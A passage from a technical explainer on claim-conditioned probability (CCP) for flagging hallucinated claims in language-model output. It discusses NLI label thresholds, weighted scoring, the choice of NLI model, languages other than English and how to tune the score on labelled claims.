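
The neutral probability doesn't directly affect the label, so with a contradiction threshold of 0.4, an alternative can count as contradicting even when the NLI model gives neutral a higher probability. This can help CCP, because a low contradiction threshold moves the labels towards the looser standard, under which "painting" and "sculpture" conflict.

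### The painting example with thresholds

The table adds invented NLI probabilities to the alternatives for "She studied painting". "Painting" itself has a probability of 0.40.

| Alternative | Probability of the word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| art | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| acting | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| sculpture | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| in | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
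| at | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Acting" is clearly a contradiction. "Art" and "sculpture" are closer calls, and their labels depend on the rule:

| Rule | "art" | "sculpture" | Calculation | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-probability labelling | entailing | neutral | 0.60/0.75 | 0.80 |
| Entailment threshold 0.5, contradiction threshold 0.4 | entailing | contradicting | 0.60/0.85 | 0.71 |
| Entailment threshold 0.7, contradiction threshold 0.4 | neutral | contradicting | 0.40/0.65 | 0.62 |

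Highest-probability labelling marks "sculpture" as neutral, even though the neutral probability is only 0.05 higher than the contradiction probability. CCP then leaves out "sculpture" altogether, and the score is 0.80 instead of 0.71.

Raising the contradiction threshold can only remove alternatives from the contradicting group, so CCP rises or stays the same. Suppose a user flags a claim when its CCP is below 0.75, and the other words in this claim score 1. With an entailment threshold of 0.5, raising the contradiction threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 raises CCP from 0.71 to 0.80, so the claim is no longer flagged. If she studied sculpture, the user misses an error. At a contradiction threshold of 0.95, even "acting" becomes neutral and CCP is 1, so no cut-off could separate this claim from the most certain ones.

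Raising the entailment threshold can only remove alternatives from the entailing group, so CCP falls or stays the same. With a contradiction threshold of 0.5, raising the entailment threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers CCP from 0.80 to 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. The claim is now flagged only because "art" no longer counts as agreement, which is a false alarm if she did study painting.

If changing the thresholds raises or lowers scores across the board, a user can partly offset this by moving the cut-off. ROC-AUC changes only if the thresholds change the ranking of claims. For example, an NLI model may assign a high contradiction probability to two different years of birth and a moderate one to two subjects of study. Lowering the contradiction threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would then leave the scores of most claims about birth dates unchanged and make claims about subjects look less certain. Whether this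 improves the ranking depends on how often the language model is wrong about each kind of fact.

The most extreme thresholds remove the benefit of the NLI model. If no alternative can reach the entailment threshold and every alternative reaches the contradiction threshold, "painting" scores its raw probability, 0.40/1.00. If no alternative can reach the contradiction threshold, every word scores 1. Other thresholds give "painting" a score from 0.40 to 1. Raw probability is therefore a natural baseline for any choice of thresholds, since running an NLI model is justified only if the resulting scores rank claims better than raw probability does.

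### Thresholds when the program uses both directions

LM-Polygraph's code runs the NLI model in both directions, so a user also has to decide whether to apply the thresholds before or after combining the results. The 0.55 for "art" could be the average of two very different results:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She studied painting | She studied art | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
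| She studied art | She studied painting | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Two programs with the same thresholds can produce different CCP scores. Suppose the entailment threshold is 0.7 and the contradiction threshold is 0.4. If a program applies them to each direction separately, "art" is entailing in the first and neutral in the second. The combined rule that Agnimo and colleagues describe labels it entailing overall, so CCP is 0.71. If a program averages the probabilities from the two directions first, "art" is below the entailment threshold and counts as neutral, so CCP is 0.62.

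### Weighting by NLI probability

A third option avoids thresholds by dividing each alternative among the groups. If p is the probability of an alternative, e its entailment probability and c its contradiction probability, then

weighted CCP = Σ p·e / Σ p·(e + c)

The written word has e = 1 and c = 0. In the example, the entailing total is

0.40 + 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.518

and the contradicting total is

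0.20 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.190

Weighted CCP is therefore 0.518/0.708, or 0.73. Weighting adds a little less than half the probability of "sculpture" to the contradicting total, whereas labeling would add all of it or none.

The main advantage of weighted CCP is that small changes in the NLI model's output change it only slightly. Suppose the contradiction probability of "sculpture" rises from 0.45 to 0.48 and its neutral probability falls from 0.50 to 0.47. Under highest-probability labelling, the label switches from neutral to contradiction and CCP drops from 0.80 to 0.71, while weighted CCP stays at 0.73.

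Weighting works less well for improbable words, because tiny NLI probabilities can then determine the score. In the earlier example, "She later married", the written word has a probability of 0.02 and the rest is on neutral verbs such as "taught" and "moved". Highest-probability labelling gives a CCP of 1. But an NLI model would rarely give these verbs a neutral probability of exactly 1. Suppose it gives each of them 0.01 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction, and the alternatives cover all the probability. Weighted CCP is then 0.0298/0.0396, or 0.75. Raising the contradiction probability to 0.05 lowers weighted CCP to 0.38. The verbs' neutral probability is still 0.94, down from 0.98, so the difference in CCP probably means very little.

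A user could reduce this problem by treating NLI probabilities below some minimum, such as 0.1, as zero. This brings back a threshold, but it affects only weak evidence.

Weighted CCP illustrates what is possible, but no published test appears to have measured how well it separates true claims from false ones. Kernel Token Contradiction, the score by Dentan and colleagues, also grades pairs of tokens instead of labelling them, but it obtains the grades without an NLI model and combines them with a different formula.

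Dentan and colleagues checked those grades on several kinds of word pairs, and the results show why a single threshold can be a poor choice. On a scale where 1 means no contradiction, 100 pairs of synonyms averaged 0.86 and 100 pairs of a word and a broader term averaged 0.84. Pairs of related but different things, such as France and Germany, averaged 0.57, but pairs of different animals averaged 0.83, so a threshold that accepted most synonyms would also accept many pairs of different animals. They argue that their score is more robust than any single grade because it combines the grades of many pairs with the probabilities of the tokens.

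### Strict and relaxed entailment between whole answers

Researchers who compare whole answers also have to turn NLI output into groups, and they have tried more ways of doing this than researchers working on CCP. Semantic entropy normally uses a strict rule, grouping two answers only if the NLI model labels each as entailing the other.

The code that Farquhar and colleagues released for semantic entropy also offers a relaxed rule, which accepts a pair if there is entailment in at least one direction and contradiction in neither. The relaxed rule groups "She studied painting" with "She studied art", while the strict rule separates them. The relaxed rule accepts exactly the same pairs as the combined rule that Agnimo and colleagues describe for CCP.

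*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) follows earlier work in using the strict rule, which requires a predicted label of entailment in both directions. Applied to an NLI model's labels, the rule produced groups that agreed with those of human annotators on 85% of pairs in one set of answers and 89% in another. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also uses this rule, with the same DeBERTa model as standard CCP.

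The strict and relaxed rules determine how two labels combine, but not how probable a label must be. *BEACON* (2026) requires an entailment probability of at least 0.5 in both directions. This is slightly stricter than choosing the most probable label, which can be entailment at a probability of only 0.45. The resulting entropy score had a ROC-AUC of 0.595 when used alone, but this single result does not show whether 0.5 was a good threshold.

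### Graded scores for whole answers

Other scores for whole answers use the NLI probabilities directly, including several that Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed in 2023. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) gives formulas for two such scores and credits one partly to them. Each score compares an answer with several other sampled answers, in both directions. The first averages the entailment probabilities, and the second subtracts the average contradiction probability from 1.

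The two scores treat neutral pairs differently. If two answers have probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.50 for neutral and 0.45 for contradiction in both directions, the first score is 0.05 and the second is 0.55. For two unrelated answers with a neutral probability of 1, the scores are 0 and 1. LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.estimators package* includes a similar score that users can base on either entailment (the default) or contradiction. CCP requires both probabilities to distinguish a change of subject from a change of fact.

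Some detectors still use graded scores. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes one that compares each sentence of an answer with other sampled answers. It averages the contradiction probabilities for each sentence and uses the highest average as the answer's score. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) describes Kernel Language Entropy, an extension of semantic entropy that replaces strict groups with a network in which NLI scores set the strength of each link between answers.

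*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats neutral more like CCP does. It compares a claim with passages from a document and balances the strongest support against the strongest contradiction, with no separate term for the neutral probability. If every passage is mostly neutral, support and contradiction are both low, and the score is near zero. In weighted CCP, a mostly neutral alternative likewise adds little to either total. But CCP is a ratio, so it can be close to 1 when almost all the alternatives are neutral, whereas a document checker's score near zero means there was little evidence either way.

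These precedents make weighting a reasonable idea for CCP, but they are weak evidence that it would work, because their NLI models compare complete answers or sentences. In CCP, the texts often stop mid-sentence or contain only part of a word, and a contradiction probability of 0.45 may then mostly reflect the NLI model's difficulty with unfinished text.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_matrix*, which compares whole answers, keeps the entailment and contradiction probabilities as well as the most probable label. The CCP code computes the same kind of probabilities but passes on only the label. To use thresholds or weights, a user therefore has to change the code that chooses the label. Weights also require changing the code that adds up the groups.

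### Tests that varied a threshold

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) shows that the choice of threshold can greatly affect performance. The researchers trained a model to score whether two whole answers are factually equivalent. Some of their uncertainty scores need a yes or no for each pair, which requires a threshold. They tested one of these uncertainty scores with several thresholds on 18 combinations of language model and dataset. ROC-AUC rose from 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.724 at 0.5 and 0.751 at 0.7, the highest threshold they tried.

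The lowest and highest results differ by 0.095, more than twice CCP's lead over token entropy on MUCH. CCP might not gain as much from better thresholds, because grouping equivalent answers takes one threshold and no separate category for a change of subject, and the equivalence scores came from a model trained for that purpose. If the result did apply to CCP, it would support a stricter entailment threshold, but it provides no information about the contradiction threshold.

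The researchers kept 0.5 for their main results even though 0.7 did better. They had designed the method without using the evaluation data, and choosing the threshold from the evaluation results would have undermined that. One version of *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in answers about images, does choose its threshold from results. It groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and automatically picks the similarity threshold with the highest ROC-AUC. This is a sensible way to tune a threshold if the final result is measured on different answers.

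No published test of CCP appears to have varied its label thresholds. Fadeeva and colleagues tested five design choices in 2024, but none was a label threshold. On MUCH, Dentan and colleagues varied the number of alternatives, the context window and the method of combining token scores, and their August 2026 comparison also varied the NLI model. It is therefore unknown whether any pair of thresholds, or weighting, would separate true claims from false ones better than choosing the most probable label.

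### Choosing thresholds on labelled claims

A user with enough labelled claims can find out for a particular application. The following procedure keeps the tuning separate from the final test:

1. Collect claims from the language model and the kind of text that the system will check, and have people label them true or false.
2. Divide the claims into a tuning set and a test set, keeping all claims from one answer together. Claims in the same answer can share tokens and errors, so splitting an answer would make the test easier than real use.
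3. Fix the NLI model, the NLI context and the direction of comparison, since changing any of them changes the NLI probabilities.
4. Run the NLI model once on every pair of texts and save all three probabilities for each direction in use. Trying another threshold then takes only arithmetic.
5. Read a sample of the pairs, including some whose two highest label probabilities are close.
6. On the tuning set, compare a small number of threshold pairs with highest-probability labelling, weighted CCP and raw probability. Use the measure that matters in practice, such as PR-AUC up to 20% recall for a tool that should raise few false alarms.
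7. Choose one setting and measure it once on the test set, alongside highest-probability labelling.

Reading the pairs' label probabilities can show whether thresholds are likely to help. If nearly every pair has one label with a probability above 0.95, moving a threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 will change few scores. Thresholds also cannot correct confident mistakes. If the NLI model wrongly gives "in" a contradiction probability of 0.97, a threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude "acting", at 0.90.

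*Anchor and Check* (2026) includes a manual check of this kind. The researchers first used exact matching to decide whether short answers agreed, then tried entailment from a small NLI model. The change lowered ROC-AUC by 0.011 to 0.026 on two question-answering tasks for every method based on agreement between answers. Of 200 pairs that the NLI model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. The researchers did not test how much the wrong merges affected each method. For CCP, the equivalent check would count both harmless alternatives labelled contradicting and conflicting alternatives labelled entailing or neutral.

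MUCH could supply tuning data because it contains 20,751 labelled claims and the 24 most probable tokens at each position. Humans checked 867 of the claims. The data suit a system that splits short answers into fragments and gives the NLI model a window of tokens, but are less suitable for claims extracted from long biographies.

### The danger of a small sample

The 100 English claims that people checked in 2024 would be far too few for tuning the thresholds, since the 95% confidence interval around CCP's ROC-AUC was about ±0.11. With 1,000 claims, 300 of them false, the interval around a ROC-AUC of 0.77 is still about ±0.03, and somewhat wider if many claims come from the same answers. We can estimate the difference between two settings more precisely, because both are tested on the same claims, but a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

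The more threshold pairs are tried, the more the best score tends to overstate real performance. Suppose twenty pairs are equally good, and chance moves each measured ROC-AUC independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the twenty will, on average, look 0.037 better than it really is, which is more than CCP's lead over token entropy on the human-labelled answers in 2026. In practice, the bias is smaller because neighbouring thresholds give similar scores on the same claims, but a separate test set is still necessary to measure any real gain.

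To estimate the uncertainty, a user can resample whole answers from the tuning set many times, with replacement, and compare the settings on each resampled set. A pair of thresholds that beats highest-probability labelling on nearly every set is a much better choice than one with the same average margin that does worse than it on a third of them. Thresholds are also safer if nearby values do almost as well. If 0.40 is excellent but 0.35 and 0.45 are poor, the good result probably depends on a few claims in the tuning set.

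With fewer than a few hundred false claims, highest-probability labelling is the better choice because it has no thresholds to fit to a small sample. The published results for CCP also mostly use it, though it may not be optimal.

A user who changes the NLI model has to choose the thresholds again. Two NLI models can assign the same label to every alternative token but with different confidence. For example, one might give "sculpture" a contradiction probability of 0.55 and the other 0.85. A contradiction threshold of 0.7 would then make "sculpture" neutral with the first model and contradicting with the second, although choosing the highest-probability label would give the same CCP with both.

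## How much the choice of inference model matters

CCP has worked about equally well with most of the NLI models researchers have tried, provided the model has separate labels for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Fadeeva and colleagues compared seven NLI models in 2024 and found almost no difference between them. In August 2026, Dentan and colleagues compared three, and CCP lost most of its accuracy with the smallest, which has only two labels.

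### The comparisons of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Fadeeva and colleagues compared seven inference models with between 22 million and 350 million parameters. They used each one to score the English biographies by Vicuna 13b, with labels from FactScore. ROC-AUC was 0.65 or 0.66 for every model, and PR-AUC was between 0.21 and 0.24. The smallest model and the standard one, which has 350 million parameters, both had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 and a PR-AUC of 0.24.

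The margin of error on each ROC-AUC was about 0.06, so a real difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily have gone undetected. Because every NLI model scored the same claims, the differences between models are more certain than the individual results, but the paper gives no margin of error for those differences. FactScore's mistakes would also make a good NLI model and a mediocre one look more alike. The test covered only one language model, one language and one kind of text.

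Still, a small effect is plausible, because at most positions the language model gives nearly all the probability to the word it writes, so the NLI labels have little influence on the score there. The choice of NLI context mattered more in the same study.

The table shows these results alongside the August 2026 results on the human-labelled answers, with 24 alternatives and a window of five tokens on each side. The two PR-AUC columns are not comparable because the 2026 figures cover only recall up to 20%.

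| NLI model | Labels | 2024: ROC-AUC | 2024: PR-AUC | 2026: ROC-AUC | 2026: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deberta-large-mnli | 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| deberta-base-mnli | 3 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, three-label version | 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | – | – |
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, two-label version | 2 | – | – | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The 2024 test also included the large and medium models from the 2026 test. The smallest models in the two tests are both versions of DeBERTa-v3-xsmall. The 2024 paper lists 22 million parameters for its version and the 2026 paper lists 70 million, but the lower figure leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

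A three-label version of this small network matched the best model in 2024, so size is unlikely to be why a two-label version did little better than guessing in 2026. The tests also differed in language, context and kind of text, but the large and medium models still worked despite the same changes.

Dentan and colleagues instead take the small model's failure as a sign that CCP needs a high-performing NLI model and the computation it requires. They had added the small model to see whether it would make CCP faster without much loss in performance. Their test supports their conclusion only if the small model failed because of its size.

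Comparing the large and medium models is a fairer way to judge the effect of size. The large model had the higher ROC-AUC in all six combinations of window and number of alternatives, by 0.01 to 0.04 on the human-labelled answers and by less than 0.01 on the automatically labelled ones. The medium model had the higher PR-AUC in all six, by 0.03 to 0.04 on the human-labelled answers and by about 0.01 on the automatically labelled ones. The six combinations use the same claims, so they are not independent tests, and the paper gives no margins of error.

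The medium model had an advantage at the top of the ranking with SAR as well as CCP. SAR also uses an NLI model, and its PR-AUC was higher with the medium model for every window and both sets of labels. The cause is unknown. A user who wants few false alarms has some reason to prefer the medium model, which also takes less compute to run.

### Models with two labels

The small model, DeBERTa-v3-xsmall-mnli-fever-anli-ling-binary, is "binary" because it chooses between two labels, "entailment" and "not-entailment", according to its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning models. Its developer trained it for zero-shot classification, which means sorting texts into categories that the model has not seen in training. A program can do this by testing whether a text entails a sentence such as "This text is about sport". It doesn't need to distinguish texts that contradict the sentence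 from texts that are neutral towards it.

CCP depends on telling contradiction from neutral, because contradicting alternatives stay in the denominator and neutral ones drop out. A program that uses a two-label model must treat "not-entailment" as one or the other, and either choice distorts the score. Treating it as contradiction keeps neutral alternatives in the denominator, while treating it as neutral drops the contradicting ones. In the painting example, a two-label model would ideally label "art" as entailment and "acting", "sculpture", "in" and "at" as not-entailment.

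| How the program reads the two labels | Calculation | CCP |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, for comparison | 0.60/0.85 | 0.71 |
| Not-entailment counts as neutral | 0.60/0.60 | 1.00 |
| Not-entailment counts as contradiction | 0.60/1.00 | 0.60 |
| Entailment counts as contradiction, not-entailment as neutral | 0.40/0.60 | 0.67 |

If not-entailment is treated as neutral, no alternative counts as contradicting the text. Every word in every claim then scores 1, because LM-Polygraph and similar programs always count the written word as entailing. All claims therefore get the same score, and ROC-AUC is exactly 0.5.

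If not-entailment counts as contradiction, "in" and "at" enter the denominator, and the score again includes claim type uncertainty. It still ignores differences in wording, so it is the token's raw probability plus the probabilities of its synonyms. It would probably rank claims about as well as raw probability alone, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 in the same test.

The last row can come about by accident. An NLI model returns a list of numbers, and the program using it must match each number to the right label. The standard model lists contradiction first, then neutral, then entailment, while the two-label model lists entailment first, then not-entailment. A program that relies on the standard order would treat "art" as a contradiction and "acting" as a change of subject. The score would then measure doubt about wording, which CCP is meant to remove, and leave out doubt about facts.

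It is still unclear what happened in August 2026, because the paper doesn't explain how the program handled the two labels. The public code for the earlier MUCH benchmark, in which Dentan and colleagues keep CCP in a separate script, may not show this either, because the published MUCH results used only the large three-label model. The program can't simply have given every claim a score of 1, because ROC-AUC would then have been 0.5 throughout. With the small model, it was between 0.56 and 0.57 on the human-labelled answers and changed slightly with the window. This was also well below the ROC-AUC for raw probability, so counting not-entailment as contradiction would explain the result only if the model also made many mistakes about entailment.

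SAR also did worse with the small model. With a window of five tokens, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.68 with the large model to 0.62, and its PR-AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.43. The missing contradiction label can't be the cause, because SAR relies on an entailment score, which a two-label model can provide. Either the small model judges entailment badly in short fragments, most of them not in English, or the program misread its output for both claim-conditioned probability and SAR.

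The model's published accuracy is little help in choosing between these explanations. The model scores 92.5% on MultiNLI but only 67.6% on ANLI, whose pairs were written by people to fool NLI models. About a third of the ANLI pairs are entailment, so a program that always answered "not-entailment" would be right about two thirds of the time.

The two-label model most likely did poorly because it was unsuitable for CCP, with its size having little effect. Rerunning the August 2026 test with the three-label version from 2024 would test this explanation. Until someone does that, the 2026 result is not good evidence against small NLI models.

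Two-label models are common enough that it is easy to pick one by mistake. Another model on Hugging Face, *DeBERTa-v3-small-mnli-fever-docnli-ling-2c*, has two classes, hence the "2c" in its name. One of its training datasets, DocNLI, merges neutral and contradiction to provide more training data. Models that check claims against documents also often have two labels, such as "supported" and "unsupported".

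The documented code of LM-Polygraph offers some protection because it looks up the labels ENTAILMENT, CONTRADICTION and NEUTRAL by name. A two-label model should therefore stop the program with an error instead of producing wrong scores, whereas a program that reads labels by position gives no warning. The lookup is case-sensitive, so a three-label model with lower-case labels would cause the same error, and the user would have to rename them.

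### Languages other than English

For MUCH, Dentan and colleagues kept the standard, English-trained NLI model because the original CCP used it. They attribute CCP's weaker results in the other languages, especially Spanish, to this model. SAR also did poorly there, which fits their explanation because both scores depend on the same NLI model.

In August 2026, the same group gave a different explanation for results in Spanish. Its own score, Kernel Token Contradiction, clearly beat CCP at the top of the ranking in English, French and German. In Spanish its lead there was smaller, and CCP overtook it beyond 20% recall. The group attributed this to a lower rate of hallucination in Spanish, which makes high precision harder to reach.

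The 2025 account is about why CCP does worse in Spanish than in English, while the 2026 account is about why another score's lead over CCP is smaller in Spanish. Both could be true, but the hallucination rate is a poor explanation for CCP's weaker results in Spanish. In MUCH, 53.0% of the Spanish answers contained at least one false claim, which is close to the 55.6% in English. The rates were 63.8% in French and 69.1% in German. A lower rate of false claims also lowers precision but does not in itself lower ROC-AUC, and the 2025 remarks about Spanish apply to the ROC curves too.

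The 2026 result for Spanish raises a doubt about the NLI explanation. Kernel Token Contradiction uses word counts from Wikipedia in each language, so an English-trained NLI model can't weaken it. If that model severely weakened CCP in Spanish, one would expect CCP to fall further behind Kernel Token Contradiction there, but it caught up. Perhaps the Wikipedia counts or the language models' own probabilities also work less well in Spanish. A better test would measure CCP's lead over token entropy in each language with both an English NLI model and a multilingual one. Dentan and colleagues recommend trying other NLI models but have not published such a comparison.

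The 2024 results for other languages show no obvious penalty. The table gives ROC-AUC for claims that people labelled.

| Language and model | CCP | Raw probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Yi 6b | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Arabic, Jais 13b | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7b | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

CCP's lead over token entropy was 0.05 to 0.13 here, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 on the English biographies. The paper is unclear about which NLI model produced these results. Fadeeva and colleagues name only the English deberta-large-mnli for their main experiments. They included a multilingual model, mDeBERTa-v3-base, in their comparison of seven NLI models, but ran that comparison in English. They also translated the Arabic biographies and claims into English with Google Translate, but don't state whether the NLI model received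 the translations.

If the Chinese and Arabic experiments used the English model, its labels were probably unreliable, and part of CCP's lead must have come from elsewhere, possibly from the rule that gives function words a score of 1. If they used the multilingual model, the results are a good sign for multilingual NLI models in general. Vazhentsev and colleagues' results for Indonesian and Romanian also show that CCP can do well outside English.

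For text in languages other than English, a three-label multilingual model is a sensible first choice. In the English comparison, the multilingual mDeBERTa-v3-base matched the standard model's ROC-AUC of 0.66. Its PR-AUC was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the standard model, a difference within the margin of error. Switching to it may therefore reduce detection performance only slightly, even if some of the text is in English.

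### Typical mistakes

Kuhn and colleagues, and later researchers, checked NLI models on whole answers and found that the models disagreed with people in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. The error rate could well be higher in CCP, which uses the models for a less usual task, comparing two short texts that differ in one word and may break off in the middle.

MultiNLI and similar collections mostly pair complete sentences, but CCP often has to compare texts such as "she studied painting" and the unfinished "she studied at". An NLI model may label this pair neutral because the second text seems about to name a school, or contradicting because the object is missing. NLI models seem to differ in how they handle fragments, since a wider window raised the large model's ROC-AUC on the human-labelled answers of 2026 and lowered the medium model's. A context that suits one NLI model may therefore not suit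 its replacement.

An older test set on Hugging Face closely resembles CCP's comparisons, because the two sentences in each pair differ by a word or so. Its 14 categories of pairs include numbers and countries. All three annotators judged that "A man stands near two women" entails "A man stands near 2 women" and contradicts "A man stands near ten women". If an NLI model treated "two" and "2" as different, CCP would count a difference in spelling as doubt about a fact. The second pair is not a contradiction in strict logic, because a man who stands near ten women also stands near two. The annotators evidently took "two" to mean exactly two, and CCP needs an NLI model to do the same.

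Approximate numbers are harder, because two different numbers can both be acceptable. Under the MUCH labelling instructions, a population figure counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value and is qualified by a word like "around". If a town has 71,000 inhabitants, "around 70,000" and "around 72,000" are both correct. An NLI model may still label them as contradictory, and CCP will then score the claim as uncertain even though either number would have been correct. The instructions require an exact match for dates, so users want the model to label any two different dates as contradictory.

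Two names usually conflict if only one can be the answer, but even people disagree about this. In the same test set, one sentence describes a brick road in England at night, and the other puts the scene in Canada. Two annotators labelled the pair contradicting and one labelled it neutral, presumably because both countries have brick roads. For CCP to detect this kind of uncertainty, the inference model has to agree with the majority. If it labels the pair neutral, a language model that splits its probability between England and Canada gets a perfect score.

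Different names can also refer to the same thing. The Max Planck Institute for Physics was called the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics until after the Second World War. An NLI model that compares only the words would probably label "director of the Max Planck Institute" and "director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute" as contradicting. Labeling them correctly requires some historical knowledge, and small NLI models can store less of it than large ones.

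The same problem is worse in fields with their own vocabulary. For example, paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. Suppose a language model writes "paracetamol" with a probability of 0.55 and gives "acetaminophen" 0.35 and "ibuprofen" 0.10. CCP should be 0.90, but if the NLI model labels "acetaminophen" a contradiction, CCP falls to 0.55 and a safe claim looks doubtful.

Training an NLI model on examples from the field can help. Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, classified claims in answers to scientific questions as entailed by the references, contradicted by them or unverifiable. Training ready-made NLI models further on data from the task worked better than more elaborate pipelines or prompting large language models. Their best-known result came from DeBERTa-v3-large, which had already been trained on five NLI datasets. This is encouraging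 for anyone who wants to apply CCP to medicine or law, but CCP compares a claim with a near copy of itself rather than with a reference text. The labels also differ, because "unverifiable" means that the references don't settle the claim, while CCP needs "neutral" to mean that the two claims state different kinds of fact. Training data for CCP would therefore have to consist of pairs of claims made by substituting a language model's own alternative tokens.

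**Overconfident probabilities.** NLI models can give their labels much higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. This matters little for standard CCP, which uses only the most probable label. Suppose an NLI model gives "acting" 0.02 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.90 for contradiction. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, raises each probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of one half, the three probabilities become 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69. CCP doesn't change, because contradiction is still the most probable label for "acting".

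Scores that use the inference model's probabilities directly do change. CVS Health's *Non-Contradiction Probability* describes a score for whole answers that averages contradiction probabilities. Its example uses deberta-large-mnli, the same model as standard CCP. The drop from 0.90 to 0.69 directly changes that score. The weighted version of CCP would change too.

### A check before adopting a model

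An NLI model's published accuracy on MultiNLI is a poor guide to how it will behave in CCP, but a user can test this in an afternoon. The user can first check the model's list of labels and run three pairs whose answers are obvious. "She was born in 1958" should entail itself, contradict "She was born in 1959" and be neutral towards "She was born in Rome". A two-label model, or a program that reads the labels in the wrong order, will fail these checks immediately. The user can then count how often each label occurs in a batch of real text, because every claim will score 1 if the model never returns a contradiction.

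The main part of the check is labeling a few hundred pairs by hand. The pairs should come from the language model and the kind of text that the system will handle, in the exact form the NLI model receives. Most alternatives are too improbable for their labels to affect the score much, so it is better to select pairs in which the written word has a probability below about 0.9 and the alternative has at least 0.05. The sample should include enough dates, other numbers, names of people, places, occupations and unfinished words to count the errors for each type. Each language the system handles needs its own sample.

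The 300 word pairs that Dentan and colleagues used to check Kernel Token Contradiction are public and can serve as a supplement. A language model wrote them, and they cover subjects from months to car models and cocktails. Testing them in a simple sentence quickly exposes gaps in an NLI model's vocabulary, but it doesn't show how often such pairs come up in practice.

The people who label the pairs should decide whether the alternative states the same fact, a competing fact or a different kind of fact, because CCP depends on that distinction. If they apply the textbook definition of neutral instead, they will mark "painting" and "acting" as neutral and approve an NLI model that does the same. They will probably disagree on some pairs. When Dentan and colleagues first labelled claims for MUCH, they allowed a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims, but dropped it because it caused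 most of the disagreements between annotators. CCP needs its neutral label, so two people should label the same pairs and agree on written rules for the difficult cases. The work is manageable, since the MUCH annotators labelled about 350 claims an hour even though they had to check facts, which is unnecessary here.

Some mistakes do much more harm than others, so the next step is to count them by type. The table shows how the CCP in the painting example changes when the NLI model mislabels an alternative whose probability is 0.10. Before the mistake, the entailing alternatives have a total probability of 0.60 and the contradicting ones 0.25, which gives a CCP of 0.71.

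| Correct label | NLI model's label | Calculation | CCP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailing | Neutral | 0.50/0.75 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Entailing | Contradicting | 0.50/0.85 | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Contradicting | Entailing | 0.70/0.85 | 0.82 | +0.12 |
| Contradicting | Neutral | 0.60/0.75 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| Neutral | Entailing | 0.70/0.95 | 0.74 | +0.03 |
| Neutral | Contradicting | 0.60/0.95 | 0.63 | −0.07 |

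Suppose two NLI models each make 30 mistakes on 300 pairs, so both are 90% accurate. If one mostly labels competing facts neutral and the other mostly labels changes of subject entailing, a typical mistake by the first moves the score three times as far. The first kind of mistake is also worse for the ranking. Competing facts and false claims are both more common where the language model is uncertain, so this mistake tends to raise the scores of the claims that a user wants to flag.

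With 300 pairs, an error rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%. With 50 pairs of a single type, such as dates, the interval is roughly 2% to 18%. These samples are large enough to show that an NLI model fails on dates, but not to choose between two models that get 88% and 91% right.

Finally, the user can recalculate CCP for whole claims, replacing the NLI model's labels with the hand labels. If hardly any claims cross the cut-off for flagging as a result, the NLI model is good enough. If many do, it is worth labelling those claims true or false to see which set of scores ranks them better. This also shows roughly how much a better NLI model could improve the ranking, since a model is unlikely to sort the alternatives better than careful people. If the hand labels don't improve the ranking, a larger NLI model probably won't either, and the remaining errors are ones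 the language model made with confidence.

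## Combining word scores and deciding which claims to flag

Before it can flag anything, a program has to turn the CCPs of a claim's words into one score. Fadeeva and colleagues subtract their product from 1:

claim uncertainty = 1 − CCP(x₁) × CCP(x₂) × … × CCP(xₙ)

Multiplying the word scores makes sense because a claim is false if any of its details is false. Each CCP also takes the earlier words as given, as a token probability does, so CCPs can be multiplied in the same way.

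### Four ways to combine the words

The 2024 study compared the product with three other rules on Vicuna 13b's English biographies. The length-normalised product is the geometric mean of the CCPs, which removes the direct effect of the number of words. The minimum uses only the lowest CCP in the claim, and the mean averages the CCPs of all its words. In each case, the program subtracts the result from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty. The table gives the test results and the uncertainty under each rule for two invented claims, one with ten words that each have a CCP of 0.95 and one with two words that have CCPs of 0.95 and 0.65.

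| Rule | Ten words at 0.95 | Words at 0.95 and 0.65 | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
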